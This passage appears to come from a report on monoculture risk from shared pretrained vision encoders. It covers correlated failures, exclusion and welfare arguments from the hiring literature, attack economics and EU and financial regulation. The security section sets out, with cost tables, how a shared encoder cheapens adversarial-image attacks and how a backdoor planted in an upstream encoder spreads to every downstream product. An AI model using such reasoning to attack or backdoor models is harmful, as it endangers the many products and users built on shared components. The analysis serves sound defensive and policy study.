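An appendix covers products that share a pretrained component, such as a frozen encoder. Let q_B be the chance that a product built on encoder B fails on a particular image. If k products share one encoder but train their other parts independently, the chance that they all fail is the average of q_B^k over the encoders that training might have produced. If each product has its own independently trained encoder, the chance is (average of q_B)^k, which is never larger than the chance with a shared encoder.

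The arithmetic from the blurred-selfie example applies here too. Suppose training has a 10% chance of producing an encoder with a certain blind spot, and that products built on such an encoder fail on the affected images 73% of the time, while other products fail on them 3% of the time. The chance that three products all fail is then about 3.9% if they share an encoder and 0.1% if they use separate ones. Cohen and colleagues conclude that repeating only the later training can't generally repair a blind spot in the shared part, which agrees with the equality argument for inheritance.

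### Whether shared failures shut more people out

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which concentrates on hiring, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture excludes more people than variety does. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and every job gets filled, 10 people go without one, whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The choice of algorithms affects only who those 10 people are.

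They also reject the argument that a single algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. When nothing is known about the algorithms, the risk to any group is the same whether firms share one algorithm or use many. It seems much less likely that 90 algorithms would all rank a group last than that one would, but with many algorithms, a person can miss out without being last on any list. If each firm has a different favourite, someone whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer.

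This is a good reply for jobs, university places and perhaps loans, where the number of places is roughly fixed. It also changes how to read the résumé simulation, which counted interviews rather than jobs. However, Hedden and Raghavan accept that the reply doesn't work where places aren't scarce. Their example is film awards, since every jury can give its prize to the same actor.

Most products built on vision encoders can serve one person without turning another away. An identity check can accept every honest customer, and a captioning app can caption images for everyone who uses it. If three such products fail the same 4% of people, those people lose service that a more varied set of products could have given them.

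Sharing needn't increase the total number of failures, though. If 100 customers use three apps and each app rejects 10 of them, there are 30 rejections whether or not the apps reject the same people. If the failures are independent, about 27 customers are rejected at least once and almost nobody is rejected by all three apps. If the apps always fail the same people, 10 customers are rejected by all three and the other 90 by none. *Picking on the Same Person* argues that concentrating rejections on the same people is worse where the service is important, because losing one opportunity may do little harm while losing all of them shuts a person out. Someone who uses only one captioning app is unaffected by whether other apps have the same fault.

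### Worse decisions from a better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than anything its users have on their own. This can happen without an attack, bias or an unexpected event.

In a model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. In one version, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of candidate pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy.

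Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Let φ be 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a firm's own ranking, so it is slightly better. Working through all the possible rankings gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
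|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks for itself | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm does its own ranking, a firm gets 1.282 with the algorithm and 1.241 without it. If the other firm uses the algorithm, it gets 1.239 with it and 1.227 without it. So both firms use the algorithm and each gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had done their own ranking.

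The loss arises because the second firm to choose gets no new information. If the algorithm has put the best candidate last, neither firm will hire that person. A second, independent ranking gives the candidate another chance. In this example, both firms miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate rankings.

In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, which has three firms, sharing lowers the average only from 0.552 to 0.551, or about 0.2%. In another, the loss is about 4%. The result also depends on what kind of mistakes the rankings contain. Under one standard model, sharing makes no difference, and under another with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms, sharing it is an improvement.

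The argument applies to few products that use vision encoders, because it requires users to compete for things that only one of them can have. Two image filters, for example, can both flag the same photograph. Picture agencies that used CLIP to choose photographs for exclusive contracts would fit the argument better, but they would share only the encoder and could still rank the photographs differently.

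Hedden and Raghavan add that a monoculture can recover the lost information by combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, a single ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. Combining encoders might likewise reduce errors that occur without an attack, but it gave little protection against attacks when researchers gave LLaVA one robust encoder and one fragile one.

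Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that a monoculture will stop people from discovering better options. If everyone sees the same record and always picks whatever has looked best so far, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another trial. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to make that mistake. Something similar could happen to encoders if developers always chose the one with the longest record, though Hedden and Raghavan didn't study that case. They also note that a little random experimentation can be enough to prevent the problem.

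### One attack, many targets

The security argument is older than the other two. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Bace and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks, so a single attack could cascade through them. Earlier that year, the Slammer worm had spread around the internet within minutes through a flaw in Microsoft's database software.

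Sharing an encoder changes an attacker's costs. Suppose developing a reliable attack on one encoder costs $10,000, trying it on each product costs another $100, and the attacker has 50 possible targets.

| Targets | Total cost | Products fooled | Cost per product fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder; one attack works on 80% | $15,000 | 40 | $375 |
| Different encoders; one attack works on 30% | $15,000 | 15 | $1,000 |
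| Different encoders; a new attack for each works on 80% | $505,000 | 40 | $12,625 |

Sharing can also make an otherwise unprofitable attack worthwhile. Suppose fooling a product is worth $500 and each attempt costs $100. With the shared encoder and an 80% success rate, each target brings in an average of 0.8 × $500 − $100 = $300, so the attacker recovers the initial $10,000 after 34 targets. With different encoders and a 30% success rate, the average falls to $50, and the attacker needs 200 targets.

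The table also shows how much the benefit of variety depends on whether attacks transfer between encoders. If attacks never worked on a different encoder, variety would raise the cost per product fooled from $375 to $12,625. If they worked 30% of the time, the cost would rise only to $1,000. Results in the transfer tests described earlier ranged from almost no effect to success on four images in five, so the real benefit could be large or small depending on the attack and the encoders.

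For adversarial images, the last row probably exaggerates the effort of attacking many encoders. Once written, the same software can attack any encoder whose weights are public. The encoder-only attacks described earlier need little computation, so attacking fifty different public encoders would take some extra computing time but not new research for each one. Encoders with private weights are harder to attack because the attacker has to rely on transfer.

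A backdoor better fits the argument that sharing makes failures systemic. Planting one takes effort each time, but one successfully planted in the original encoder reaches everyone who downloads it.

Unlike a computer worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next, an adversarial image does nothing until someone gives it to a product. The damage therefore grows with the number of products that process the image. A picture posted in public can still reach many of them at once, since search engines, moderation filters and captioning tools may all process it.

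Sharing also helps defenders. They can study one encoder closely instead of fifty superficially, and a single robust replacement can serve every product that used the original. Hedden and Raghavan similarly think discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm. These benefits depend on someone inspecting the encoder and on developers installing the replacement. The version records and notices described earlier would make installation easier but not automatic.

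Defenders may also be able to keep the shared encoder but vary its copies. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that a software monoculture is a sensible defence when combined with automatic variation, such as arranging each computer's memory differently. Adding random noise to images before they reach an encoder is a rough, weaker equivalent.

### What regulators have adopted

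Financial authorities have raised the monoculture argument most directly. *Picking on the Same Person* notes that Gary Gensler, who then chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had voiced the same concern. The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies. Its report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, and so worsen periods of market stress. The report is advice to national authorities and has no legal force. It concerns financial decisions and does not address image encoders specifically.

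The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines systemic risk more by a model's capabilities than by how widely it is shared. Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", a phrase that fits vulnerabilities inherited from a shared encoder well.

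The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Even if the 256 processors OpenAI used to train CLIP had run at peak speed for the full 12 days, they would have performed about 3 × 10²² operations, or one three-hundredth of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many registered businesses use it, but people who download a public encoder don't have to register. An old, small encoder inside thousands of products could therefore cause widespread failures without meeting the legal definition.

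The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, credit and biometric identification, are more useful for finding shared encoders. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to cover, where relevant, any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. A regulator could compare different companies' documents to see which products share an encoder and which providers changed its weights. The documents go to authorities, not the public, so an outside tester would still have to ask the vendor.
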